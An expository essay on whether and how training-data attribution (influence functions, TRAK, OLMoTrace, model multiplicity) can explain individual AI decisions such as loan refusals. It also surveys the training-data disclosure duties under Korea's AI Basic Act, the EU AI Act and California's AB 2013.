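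The calculation takes three to five times as much computing power as training the model, and it must be repeated for every output. A lender explaining 500 refusals would need the computing power of 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. The method also works only if a slight change in an example's weight has a steady effect, which many standard training procedures do not ensure. Developers can often find a variant that does, but this may take work. One workaround treats the first few hundred training steps as a fixed starting point, but the method then cannot trace the influence of data used in those steps. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the underlying technique, applied it to models with up to 2 billion parameters.

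Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the cost by making each backward pass measure a combination of many outputs. They then estimate the influence on each output from these combinations. For 500 outputs, with 1% of the data removed, they obtained these scores:

| Backward passes | Image classifier | Small language model |
|---|---|---|
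| 500 (one per output) | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

Using a tenth of the passes therefore reduces the agreement by more than half. Each pass in the version with fewer passes also needs a matching forward calculation, so the saving is smaller than it appears in the table. For language models, both groups tested only fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their language model on 2,048 examples, a tiny fraction of what pre-training uses.

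### One run or many

Fixing the randomness gives a clear answer about one network, but a developer who retrains normally gets different starting parameters and a different order of examples. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat the trained model as a random draw. On this view, removing an example changes the probabilities of the possible outputs:

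influence of z = Δ(outputs after training with z, outputs after training without z)

Here Δ measures the difference between two distributions, such as the change in the average output or in how much the outputs vary. Which examples count as influential can depend on the measure chosen. In a small experiment with one input, removing a certain example changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. A lender that looked only at averages would overlook a training loan like this, even though it helps keep decisions consistent from one retraining to the next.

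Mlodozeniec and colleagues also use this idea to defend influence functions. They describe the retraining test as noisy but still valid: when a prediction about removing one example doesn't match a retrained network, the method may have predicted the distribution of outcomes well and that one retraining may have been unusual. They prove that under certain conditions, and after long enough training, influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through the whole training run, even if the error has many low points. On a small dataset, the correlation between the results of the two methods reached about 90% late in training.

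The noise is a serious obstacle to explaining a refusal. Suppose that 60% of networks trained on all the loans refuse our applicant, and 61% of those trained without one particular loan do. The lender would need to train about 19,000 networks with the loan and 19,000 without it before the difference was twice its standard error. With a more efficient estimate, the lender might detect the effect using less computing, but the effect would still be only one percentage point.

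The lender's own network refused the applicant, so MAGIC's focus on that network seems closer to what the applicant wants to know. But if 40% of runs on the same data would have accepted them, the refusal is partly due to the random starting parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that this variation cannot be attributed to the data, so no list of loans could explain it.

### A fact taught fifty times

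Tracing is also harder for language models because many documents may contain the same information. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained models on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. The models could have learned these facts only from the researchers' own documents, so the correct sources were known. The researchers then tested whether each attribution method could find those sources.

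TRAK, a popular method, found the right document about 90% of the time when one document taught each function, but fewer than 10% of the right documents when 50 taught each function. Adding documents that looked like the test question but concerned other functions reduced its success almost to zero. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout because each function had a distinctive name.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two features of the usual calculation. Most methods average over every word in a document, although only a few words may state the fact. The usual error measure also gives almost no weight to words that the model already predicts confidently. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct word, then:

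slope of the usual error = (1 − p) × slope of the negative log-odds

At p = 0.99, only 1% of the slope remains. A document can therefore appear unimportant because the model has learned its key word well. When Yu and colleagues used the log-odds instead and kept only the highest-scoring words in each document, six methods found 35 to 72 percentage points more of the right documents.

They also checked the log-odds change by retraining on a different set of facts. Removing the documents that TRAK originally ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy by 8%, compared with 40% when TRAK used the new error measure. Yu and colleagues still advise caution in using attribution methods for real decisions. *DATE-LM*, an earlier comparison by Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), found that no method was best at every task and that simpler techniques were sometimes competitive.

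Finding the sources of a fact is also different from answering the retraining question. If 50 documents teach the same fact, all 50 are sources, but removing any one of them will probably leave the answer unchanged. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, in which the output appears only if training includes group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. With all four present, removing any single group changes nothing. Removing groups 1 and 2 together eliminates the output, although adding up their separate effects would predict no change. The example of the applicant with both a bankruptcy and a court judgment works the same way.

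### Matching text

A much quicker way to connect an output with training data is to search the data for passages that match parts of the output word for word. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is open.

A match shows that the text was in the training data, but is not evidence that it caused the answer. If a model writes "we regret to inform you", a search may find thousands of documents containing the phrase, and the model would almost certainly have written it without any one of them. Influence can also exist without a match. The Hal scene shared little wording with the assistant's refusal, and the number lists that passed on a love of cats did not mention cats. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) also distinguishes causal influence from similar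 wording. It compares its own method with others by removing the top 20, 50 or 100 examples and retraining from scratch, which takes so much compute that the comparison covers only four outputs.

Searching the training data is still useful for finding examples that may have influenced an output. If a loan officer reads in a language model's output that applicants from a certain town rarely repay, a matching article in the training data would give the lender something to investigate. The lender would need to show that the output changes when the model is trained without the article before claiming that the article caused it.

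### What the examples would tell an applicant

Even perfect attribution may not produce a short explanation. In the model that predicts the mean label, removing any one of the 40 defaults lowers the prediction by about 0.006, and removing any one of the 60 repayments raises it by about 0.004. Because all 40 defaults tie for the largest effect, any ten named in a letter would be an arbitrary selection, and the letter would omit the other 30 defaults and every repayment.

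The influence estimates also don't add up to the prediction. The formula gives the 40 defaults a total effect of −0.24 and the 60 repayments a total of +0.24, which sum to zero. This happens whenever training reaches a minimum, because the slopes of all the examples then cancel out. Unlike SHAP contributions, influence estimates don't divide up a total, so it would be wrong to say that a loan was "responsible for 5%" of a refusal based on its influence.

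Grosse and colleagues found a similar spread in large language models. A few texts had much more influence than most, but the total influence was spread over many texts. They took this as a sign that typical behaviour does not come from memorising a few passages. The ten most influential texts may therefore account for very little of an answer.

Suppose one loan decided the case, and the lender can prove it by retraining. The refusal letter could say, "Without the record of a borrower who defaulted in 2016, we would have approved your application." Apart from the borrower's privacy, the problem is that the applicant could do very little with this. They can't change what a stranger did, and the letter doesn't mention which of their own details counted against them. But if the borrower had in fact repaid, and retraining on the corrected record led to approval, the applicant would have good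 grounds for challenging the refusal. The lender or an auditor would have to discover the error, though, because the applicant can't check someone else's loan.

### Who wants to see training examples

Research on users suggests that this information mainly interests developers. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, interviewed ten people who built or used machine learning in fields such as health and recruitment. None had heard of training-data attribution. Those who only used a system were generally not interested in its training data, and one who was curious about how a system worked had no time to look into it. Developers cared a great deal about training data because faulty data caused many of their problems.

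The researchers then surveyed 31 developers, who had to investigate mistakes by a bird classifier and a credit-scoring model. They could choose to see between one and ten training examples. In 64% of cases they chose ten, saying that a group gave them a better overview of the error, and nobody chose one or two. Since ten was the maximum, some might have wanted more. In 38% of cases the developers wanted to know the effect of removing examples, which most attribution methods estimate. In 39% they preferred to know the effect of giving examples more weight, and in 23% the effect of changing the examples' labels.

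The samples were small and partly recruited through the researchers' own contacts, and they didn't include people whom a system had refused. An applicant has more at stake than an employee using a chatbot and might be more curious about the data. But the developers preferred groups of examples, and if specialists looking for an error want at least ten, a single example in a refusal letter is unlikely to tell an applicant much.

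### Tracing the explanation itself

Attribution can also show where an explanation came from. Suppose the lender tells refused applicants how much more income they would have needed, and the average is 10,000. That figure depends on the model's parameters, and therefore on the old loans used to train it. Artelt and Hammer (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations*, looked for the training examples that push such figures up.

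The software trains a network one example at a time. After each adjustment, it estimates how far the refused applicants are from approval and records whether that distance grew or shrank. It repeats this with the examples in different random orders and averages the results. To save time, it estimates the distance from the gap between the network's scores for "accept" and "refuse" instead of calculating how much an applicant would need to change.

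Artelt and Hammer tested the method on records of diabetes patients and on a standard set of 1,000 German loan applications. They removed between 1% and 30% of the examples, starting with the most influential, and retrained. In almost all cases, the average change people needed became significantly smaller. Removing the examples that contributed most to accuracy often had the opposite effect, so the loan applications that make a model accurate are not necessarily the ones that make approval hard to get.

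They also looked for examples that widened the gap between men and women in how much the worst-placed applicants had to change. Removing these examples narrowed the gap in the loan data, but they tested this only on the data split where the gap had been largest. An auditor could use a list of such examples to decide which old loans to inspect, but the list wouldn't show that the lender should delete them. The networks became less accurate after the removals, and a lower income requirement may mean approving more people who will default.

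A letter that gives the required income is true of the network in use even if nobody knows which loans produced the figure. The list of loans helps answer the applicant's other question, which is why the network weighs income as it does. A lender with its own records and a small network can now realistically test a possible answer by retraining the network without a suspect group of loans. A lender that rents a language model usually has neither the training data nor the means to retrain, so it would have to rely on what the supplier discloses.

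## What affected people can be told about training data

Suppliers' disclosure duties vary by country and kind of model. Article 34 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires a plan for explaining the AI's result, the main criteria used and an overview of the training data. According to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, this overview covers data that companies use to apply the AI as well as to develop it. The Act's high-impact uses include loan assessments, job assessments and public bodies' decisions about eligibility, according to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

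The plan has to go only as far as is technically feasible. In the Korean text this limit comes before all three items, so it seems to apply to each of them. It matters most for the criteria, since a lender may be unable to reduce a network with two hundred inputs to a short list. It should matter much less for the data. A lender that trained its model on its own 200,000 loans needs no new technique to write down where they came from. A lender that rents a language model may know nothing about the training data because the supplier hasn't told it. A lender that uses the feasibility limit to excuse this is reading the limit too broadly, because the obstacle is access to information rather than technology.

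### Whether the duty applies at all

An AI system that assesses loans is not automatically high-impact. Eichen's IAPP article on the Act describes a two-step test from the ministry's guidelines. The company first asks whether it uses the AI in a listed area, and then whether the AI could significantly affect someone's life, safety or fundamental rights. If a person with proper authority really reviews the output and makes the final decision, the system usually isn't high-impact. If the person approves the output without really reviewing it, the system probably is.

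So a lender whose officers study every application may not have to provide an overview of the training data, even if the AI score influences their decisions. The lawyer Kang Ji-won, whose comments 김 reported, said that companies would have to establish how much an AI score affected the officer's decision, and asked for clearer criteria. Many companies seem unsure. The newspaper ETNews reported that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries about the Act by late September 2026, 117 of them about what counts as high-impact.

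Korea's Credit Information Act may help loan applicants more than the AI Basic Act does, because it already lets people object to an automated credit assessment and ask for an explanation of it. It gives no equivalent right to people refused a job, so the AI Basic Act may matter more to them.

### What goes into the overview

The ministry published draft rules in September 2025. Under these rules, as summarised in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, companies were expected to keep an internal overview of the data's types, sources, preprocessing and representativeness, and of any synthetic data. The ministry released its guidelines on these duties on 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology released guidelines*.

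The guidelines include a form that companies can use to describe a dataset. It has spaces for the dataset's name, file format, last update, number of records and size, and for why and how the company collected the data. The company also describes any preprocessing, gives the share of records in each category, and explains why it added any synthetic data and which model produced them. The example for the categories is a set of factory pictures in which 70% of the products are sound and 30% are faulty. A lender would presumably write "94% repaid, 6% defaulted". That would be accurate, but the form has no space for comparing those borrowers with current applicants.

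Developers and the companies that use their AI have different tasks. Eichen sets them out in detail, and these are the ones that concern explanations:

| Task | Developer | Company using the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Making explanation possible | Documents how the system works and its limits, and adds technical measures | No separate duty |
| Describing the data | Records format, size, quantity, collection criteria and preprocessing | No separate duty |
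| Explaining to users | No separate duty | Decides who can get an explanation, when, of which functions, with what content and how |
| Publishing the plan | No separate duty | Posts the responsible department, the procedure and how to make a request |

The company therefore has to publish how to ask for an explanation, but not the explanation itself. A lender could comply with a web page that gives a department, a telephone number and a form, but no information about its data. Companies must also post user-protection measures and a manager's contact details, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*.

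In the guidelines, the ministry treats the overview as a record for the developer's own use and lets the developer choose which parts to pass on. The lender then chooses which of those parts to share with users. Each company can therefore keep information about the data from reaching an applicant without breaking the rules.

The guidelines also contain a sample exchange about an invented medical product. A user asks what data the company trained it on and whether the data could be biased towards some groups. Staff are supposed to look up the dataset's composition by race, sex and age, but the sample reply gives none of these figures. It mentions several hundred thousand anonymised X-rays and patient records from Korea and abroad, says the company tried to collect varied data, and warns that some groups or diseases may be less well covered. A patient still couldn't tell whether the warning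 applies to them. Companies will probably copy this reply, and applicants who ask about bias will then be told only that it is possible, which they already knew.

### Fines and amendments

The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. BKL, a Korean law firm, lists three breaches that can lead to a fine: failing to tell people in advance that a product uses AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying a corrective order. A poor explanation plan isn't on the list, so a lender that gave no overview of its training data would apparently risk a fine only if the ministry ordered it to provide one and it refused.

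Nobody has yet paid a fine, because the government suspended fines and investigations for at least a year. Eichen notes that the ministry can still issue corrective orders, though it would probably find few violations without investigating. The suspension ends in January 2027. 김 (2026) reported in ETNews that the Korea Enterprises Federation said on 8 December 2026 that it had asked for an extension (*경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*). The federation argues that important details are still missing, including the final notice on what companies offering high-impact AI must do. Smaller companies have hardly started preparing. In a survey of 101 start-ups presented in January, 2% said they had a plan and were preparing to comply.

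Amendments have not yet changed the duty to describe data. Those that took effect on 21 July 2026 concern public bodies' purchases of AI products and support for people who have difficulty using AI, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). 안's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (2026) surveys nine more that members of parliament proposed between late June and early August. One would state in law that developers may train AI on data that isn't personal. Another would classify AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact, which would extend the duty to many more decisions about people. None of the bills it describes would require companies to tell the people affected more about the data.

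### Public summaries in Europe and California

Some laws require public descriptions of training data whether or not anyone has been refused anything. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models a lender might rent, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025.

Developers must name the large public datasets they used and report whether they also used licensed data, data from their own users, or synthetic data. For text collected from the web, they must describe their crawlers and list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A larger developer that collected text from 5 million domains would leave 4.5 million of them unlisted.

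Developers filling in the template report the total amount of data only in broad bands. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a developer that used 2 billion tokens ticks the same box as one that used 9 trillion. The Commission wanted summaries to be wide in scope but not technically detailed, partly so that copyright holders could see whether developers might have used their work. Copyright holders can look for their own website in the list, but a refused applicant has nothing comparable to look for.

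Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers who offer generative AI to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, how the data serve the system's purpose, the approximate number of data points and the period of collection. Developers must also report whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, whether they bought or licensed any of the data, and whether they used synthetic data.

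| | Korea, Article 34 | EU template | California, AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | High-impact AI, including small credit models | General-purpose models | Generative AI |
| Where people find the description | Through a procedure the company sets | In a public summary | On the developer's website |
| Detail about sources | The company chooses what to release | Large public datasets and the biggest web domains, by name | Sources or owners, in summary |

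Neither the EU template nor the Californian law covers the loan formula or a network that only scores applications. Korea's law covers both, but it guarantees the public much less information than the other two do.

The AI company xAI sued to stop the Californian law in December 2025. It argued that the law would violate the US Constitution by taking its trade secrets without compensation and forcing it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. The summary the law requires can be very general. A company that discloses only that it used "public web data" reveals little to competitors or anyone else.

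### What developers have published

Developers were describing their data in general terms before these laws applied. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported training them on "a proprietary mix of publicly available information on the Internet", as well as non-public data from other companies, data from paid contractors and from users who had agreed to this, and data it had generated itself.

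If our applicant's lender uses one of these models, the applicant can learn that it has probably processed a lot of public writing about credit and debt, but not whether any of that writing was about people in their town or occupation. They also can't find out whether the contractors' data included loan assessments, or what the writers of those assessments considered a good reason for refusal.

Meta's model card for Llama 4, also from 2025, is more specific and lists "publicly shared posts from Instagram and Facebook" among the training data. Someone who has posted publicly about their debts on either site therefore knows that the posts may have been in the data. This could justify asking Meta about privacy, but it isn't evidence that the posts affected a lender's decision. The lender's model could also have received the posts in another way, for example if a loan officer pasted them into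 the application.

At the other extreme, anyone can search the OLMo models' open training data for a town or a phrase. But an applicant who wants a summary would have to write it themselves, and this degree of openness mainly helps researchers and auditors.

### Lenders that never saw the data

Under Korea's rules, a lender that buys a finished system can comply by adopting the developer's explanation plan, if the developer has already taken the required measures and the lender hasn't materially changed the system. Eichen notes that the guidance doesn't define "adopt", but thinks the lender must at least build the plan into its own procedures. BSA, a software industry group, had asked the ministry to delete a paragraph of the draft decree that it thought would confuse developers' responsibilities with users'.

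A lender that builds its own loan assessor on a general-purpose language model has a harder task, because it must document training data, most of which it has never seen. It has this duty because the guidance lists putting such a model into a high-impact system as one of the changes that make a company a developer. For openly available models whose data are unknown, the ministry suggests recording the type of source, such as "public data" or "third-party licence". The lender can do this honestly, but an applicant who asks about the data may be told only the type of source.

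Companies can address this in their contracts with suppliers. Eichen advises them to ask suppliers for documentation early. A large bank could refuse to buy from a supplier that won't describe its training data, but a small lender probably has to accept whatever the supplier provides.

### Secrets, privacy and copyright

Korean companies may remove genuine trade secrets from what they publish, as Baker Botts notes. Some facts about data are valuable to competitors, such as which supplier sells unusually good repayment records. But a rival gains little from learning that a lender's data end in 2022, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold that date. Companies must also keep their compliance documents for five years and give them to the ministry on request. Officials can therefore see information that isn't available to applicants, much as the Court of Justice arranged for disputed material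 in CK's case.

Protecting past borrowers' privacy limits what a lender can publish, even if it wants to be open. Suppose that each year it publishes the total number of loans that have ended and how many of them defaulted. For one village, the totals go from 20 loans and 1 default to 21 loans and 2 defaults. A neighbour who knows whose loan ended that year can tell that the borrower defaulted. The lender can prevent this by rounding the figures or leaving out small groups. But then an applicant from the village cannot find out exactly how many people like them were in the data, and they have more reason than most to ask.

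A supplier that names the books it used gives their publishers evidence for a copyright lawsuit, so it has a reason to describe them as vaguely as the law permits. Publishers need the titles, but our applicant would gain almost nothing from a list of a million books. A paragraph on how the lender's records define a missed payment might help the applicant a lot, but a disclosure law written for publishers will not produce one.

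### Several rounds of training

A language model's data can come from several companies. Suppose a supplier trains a model on 15 trillion tokens of text. A software firm then trains it further on 3,000 loan assessments written by officers at another bank, and our lender adds instructions and ten examples of its own. At 500 tokens each, the assessments contain 1.5 million tokens, one ten-millionth of the supplier's total.

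It would be better to describe each stage separately, starting with the one closest to the decision, than to arrange the description by volume, which would give nearly all the space to the supplier's text. Our applicant would most want to know about the assessments, because they show the model what another bank's officers treated as grounds for refusal. The ten examples matter for the same reason, even though they are part of the input rather than training data. The EU template covers both pre-training and later training, but only training done by the supplier.

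### Paperwork and performance

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, objected in 2025 that duties like Korea's reward paperwork over performance. The objection has some merit. A lender with a sixty-page file on its data can have a worse model than a lender with a one-page file, and an applicant is better off with the better model. The file also costs money that a start-up might have spent on testing. An AI developer quoted by the Korea Enterprises Federation complained that companies that build their documentation around provisional rules may have to redo it when the rules change.

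Performance figures also depend on data. Suppose a lender reports that 95% of the people its model would accept repay their loans. Applicants would also like to know how many of the people it refuses would have repaid, but the lender usually can't tell them, because it never lent those people money. If the lender tested the model only on borrowers it had once accepted, the figures are weak evidence of how the model performs on everyone else. Readers can't tell this from the 95% figure alone, so they also need a sentence describing the test data.

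The objection is therefore strongest against documents that nobody uses. A law could require the lender to report error rates for different groups and describe the records behind those rates. This duty would concern performance, though part of it would still involve paperwork.

### How readers use descriptions of data

Few researchers have tested such descriptions on the public. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, asked people what they would want to know about a system's training data, then showed people descriptions of the data behind four systems. The descriptions could affect how much people trusted a system and helped them judge whether it was fair. Both are judgements about the system as a whole, and the study doesn't establish that people came to understand a particular decision or that their trust became more accurate.

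*EUCA* (Jin and colleagues, 2021) included information about the dataset among twelve forms of explanation that people can follow without technical knowledge. The researchers showed the forms on cards, which 32 members of the public used to design explanations for four tasks. The researchers classed dataset information as supplementary, along with information about the system's performance, and separate from the features, examples and rules that account for an output. It seems right to treat it as supplementary in a refusal letter too.

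In *EXMOS* (2024), Bhattacharya and colleagues ran two studies, one with 70 healthcare experts and one with 30, in which the experts tried to improve a prediction model by correcting its data. Explanations of the model alone were not enough to guide the corrections. Explanations of the data helped the experts understand what had changed afterwards, and combining the two worked best. The experts could edit the data and see the result, which a refused applicant can't do, so their experience is a better guide to what an auditor needs than to what an applicant needs.

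Interviews by Nguyen and colleagues suggested that time is also a limit. A lender could put a few sentences in the letter, link to a page of figures, and keep the full record for officials. Those sentences need care because most people will read nothing else.

### A description for our applicant

Here is what the lender might write about the network with two hundred inputs:

> We trained our system on 200,000 personal loans that our 40 branches made between 2012 and 2022. Six percent of the borrowers defaulted, and 3% had been self-employed for less than two years. We have no repayment results for people we refused. Before 2016, our records counted agreed payment breaks as missed payments. We added no artificial records.

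It takes less than a minute to read, and most of its sentences give an applicant something to work with:

| Statement | What it supports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Loans from 2012 to 2022 | An objection that the data are out of date, if jobs or prices in the area have since changed | Whether older loans still affect the network's decisions |
| 6% defaulted | A rough idea of how common default was | How common it was among people like the applicant |
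| No results for refused people | Doubt about how well the network judges people the lender used to turn away | How many of them would have repaid |
| 3% newly self-employed | The network had about 6,000 such borrowers to learn from | Whether they defaulted more often, and whether self-employment counted against this applicant |
| Payment breaks recorded as missed payments | A reason to check the date and cause of the applicant's own missed payment | How much the old records changed the network |
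| No artificial records | The lender didn't invent borrowers to fill gaps | Errors in the real records |

The sentence about payment breaks is the most useful, but a description based on the Korean form could easily omit it, since the form mostly covers formats and quantities. If our applicant's only missed payment was in 2015, during a break the lender had agreed to, the applicant can ask the lender to correct the record and rerun the application. The lender already knows that the network accepts the same application without the missed payment, so the correction would reverse the refusal.

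The same error in other people's records may have worked in applicants' favour. If borrowers on agreed breaks usually repaid, counting them as borrowers who missed payments would have made missed payments look less risky than they were. A network trained on corrected records might count a genuine missed payment more heavily against an applicant. Readers can learn of the error from the description, but the lender would have to retrain the network to find out how much difference the error made.

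## Whether explaining one decision requires the training data

The argument that nobody can faithfully explain a single decision by a large model runs like this:

1. A faithful explanation of a decision has to give what produced it.
2. The model's parameters produced the decision.
3. The training data produced the parameters.
4. Nobody can fully summarise the training data.
5. So nobody can give a faithful explanation of the decision.

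Premise 4 is false for some models. For example, fitting a least-squares model with ten features requires only 77 totals from the old loans, however many loans there are. But the premise is probably true of large networks, so we can grant it for the lender's network, which has two hundred inputs. The argument then depends on the other three premises and on the word "produced", which covers both the network's calculation, which takes a fraction of a second, and its training, which ended before the applicant applied.

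### Two lenders with the same parameters

Least squares, as we saw, fits the same line to set A and set B, two different groups of four past borrowers. Suppose lender A trained its model on set A and lender B trained its model on set B. Both use this formula:

estimated chance of repayment = 1 − (missed payments ÷ 3)

Both lenders approve anyone whose estimated chance is at least one half. Someone with two missed payments applies to both, and both estimate one third and refuse. One missed payment would have given an estimate of two thirds, so both lenders can truthfully say, "We would have approved you if you had missed only one payment." Because they use the same formula, any other statement about how it treats applicants is also true at both lenders or at neither. If a faithful explanation had to include the training data, the lenders would have to give this person different explanations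 of the same calculation.

We can put this more generally. Let θ be the parameters, x the application, r any random draw the software makes, and D the training data. The output is a function of the first three:

output = f(θ, x, r)

Once these are fixed, D makes no further difference:

P(output | θ, x, r, D) = P(output | θ, x, r)

The training data affect a lender's decisions only through the model's parameters, a relationship statisticians call conditional independence. A lender that can run its model already has those parameters. Different records would usually have led to different parameters, though, and someone who doesn't know the parameters can predict the decisions better after seeing the data.

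The exception is a nearest-neighbour model, because the lender has to consult stored records to explain a refusal, though only the few closest to the applicant.

The lender also has to keep the computer's arithmetic the same. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept models, records and thresholds the same and changed only how computers multiplied and added. With faster, less precise multiplication, a language model with 4 billion parameters reversed 41 of 204,204 decisions on one chip and 39 on another. Of the people whose decision changed on at least one chip, only 38% had it change on both. In an employment task, a larger model selected 54% of people instead of 45% when it ran at 8-bit precision, although this setting can also round the model's parameters. A lender that reruns an application to explain a refusal should therefore use the system that made the decision,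 but it doesn't need the old loans in the training data.

Premise 2 can also fail because a person made the decision. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. A perfect account of the model would have explained very little about a rejection. The officers read essays and recommendation letters and used the score only as a rough guide. A loan officer with a two-page form may rely on a model's score much more.

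### What only the history can show

The sceptic can reply that lenders A and B have the same formula but different grounds for trusting it. One in three of lender A's borrowers with two missed payments repaid, which matches the formula's estimate. Lender B has never lent to anyone with two missed payments, so its estimate comes from a straight line drawn between people who missed one payment and a person who missed three. Four loans are hardly evidence for either lender, but the same difference can arise with 200,000 loans if an applicant has an unusual combination of features.

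This is a good reply, because an applicant may want to know whether the refusal was reasonable as well as how it came about. Suppose the network refuses someone who applied by telephone but accepts the same application when the lender marks it as made online. The lender can report this truthfully without looking at any old loans, but it can't tell from the network alone whether telephone applicants are riskier.

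The old records might show whether applying by telephone is linked to default. Suppose that 4,000 of the 200,000 loans began with a telephone call. Of these, 3,600 came from one town in the year its main factory closed, and 900 of those borrowers (25%) defaulted. Among the other 400 telephone borrowers, 24 (6%) defaulted, the same rate as for borrowers in general. The telephone probably had nothing to do with the defaults, and the network has picked up the effect of the factory closing. These few counts are enough to challenge the refusal without summarising the other 196,000 loans. The lender could also reach the same conclusion without the training data, by checking whether recent telephone borrowers repay.

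A wrong record that the network has memorised is harder to find. Suppose the only harbour pilot in the old loans repaid in full, but a clerk recorded a default. A second pilot now applies, and the network rejects the application. It accepts the same application if the lender changes the pilot's yearly pay to monthly pay. Checking the new application reveals no error, because every entry is correct. Recent results don't help either, because there are no other pilots. The lender has to find the old record, perhaps with the help of influence estimates, and discover that it is wrong.

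The letter about yearly pay is still true, but the lender no longer has a good reason for the refusal. The data therefore matter here, but the pilot needs only one of the 200,000 records, so it is irrelevant that the full set cannot be summarised.

### Equal accuracy and opposite decisions

Premise 3 overstates the data's role. People choose the inputs and the type of model, and training usually starts from random numbers. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) point out in *Model Multiplicity* that each such choice can lead to a different model with about the same accuracy. Model multiplicity here means that several equally accurate models decide some individual cases differently. Black and her co-authors also use the term for models that make the same decisions in different ways.

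A small example from Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, shows how far this can go. Here it is with loans. A lender has 100 past borrowers, 25 in each of four groups:

| Borrowers | What happened | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rent nor self-employed | Defaulted | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| Self-employed only | Repaid | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
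| Rent only | Repaid | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Rent and self-employed | Defaulted | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Each model gives a weight to renting and a weight to self-employment, adds them up and applies a threshold. No such model can get all four groups right. The most it can get right is 75 decisions out of 100, and all four models do so. Yet any two of them disagree about 50 borrowers, and every borrower is approved by at least one model and refused by at least one other. A self-employed renter whom model 2 refuses could read all 100 records and still not learn why the lender uses model 2 instead of model 1.

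A more flexible model could fit all 100 borrowers, so the lender could avoid the problem in this case. Accuracy also limits how much any two models can disagree. They can only make opposite decisions about someone if one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about can't exceed the sum of their error rates. That limit is 50% here, where each model is wrong about 25% of people, and would be 10% if each were wrong about 5%.

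Random starting numbers alone can reverse a decision. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 networks to classify medical images, 50 for each combination of dataset and network type. The networks in each group of 50 had the same training data and differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. Except for two networks, there was no statistically significant difference in accuracy within the groups. But the share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% to 50%, depending on the combination. For a patient with such an image, even the complete training data could not explain why the hospital's network gave one diagnosis and not another.

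### How many people it affects

Estimates vary widely because researchers look for different things. Marx and colleagues looked for the worst case in eight datasets about reoffending. For each person, they checked whether the most accurate linear model's prediction would be reversed by another model with an error rate at most one percentage point higher. This was possible for between 4% and 53% of people, depending on the dataset. On the COMPAS data the figure was 44%, and switching to a single alternative model changed the predictions for 17%. When the researchers only varied the settings of a standard method, these figures fell to 10% and 7%. The lower figures seem a better guide to how often predictions would change by accident, while the higher ones indicate how much freedom a developer has to favour or exclude particular people.

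Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured the problem by training many models on different samples of the same records. In one experiment, 100 simple models all predicted that a certain person would reoffend but split over another. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of the models, picked at random, agree about someone. If B₀ of B models refuse a person and B₁ approve:

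self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

A value of 1 means that every model agrees, and a value of about 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, nearly a quarter of the people in the COMPAS data had values of about 0.5. Each of these models learned from different records, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of random starting numbers. It does show how much can depend on whose records happen to be in the data. *Observational Multiplicity* names this source of variation and traces it to circumstances outside the developer's control.

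The results can be much more reassuring. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 similarly accurate models to predict whether people leaving prison in Catalonia would return. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people, and two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time. Most disagreements were about people whose risk scores were near the threshold. The researchers did not allow any sign of a prisoner's progress to raise the risk score, and they selected models with similar error rates for different groups, which may have kept the predictions close together.

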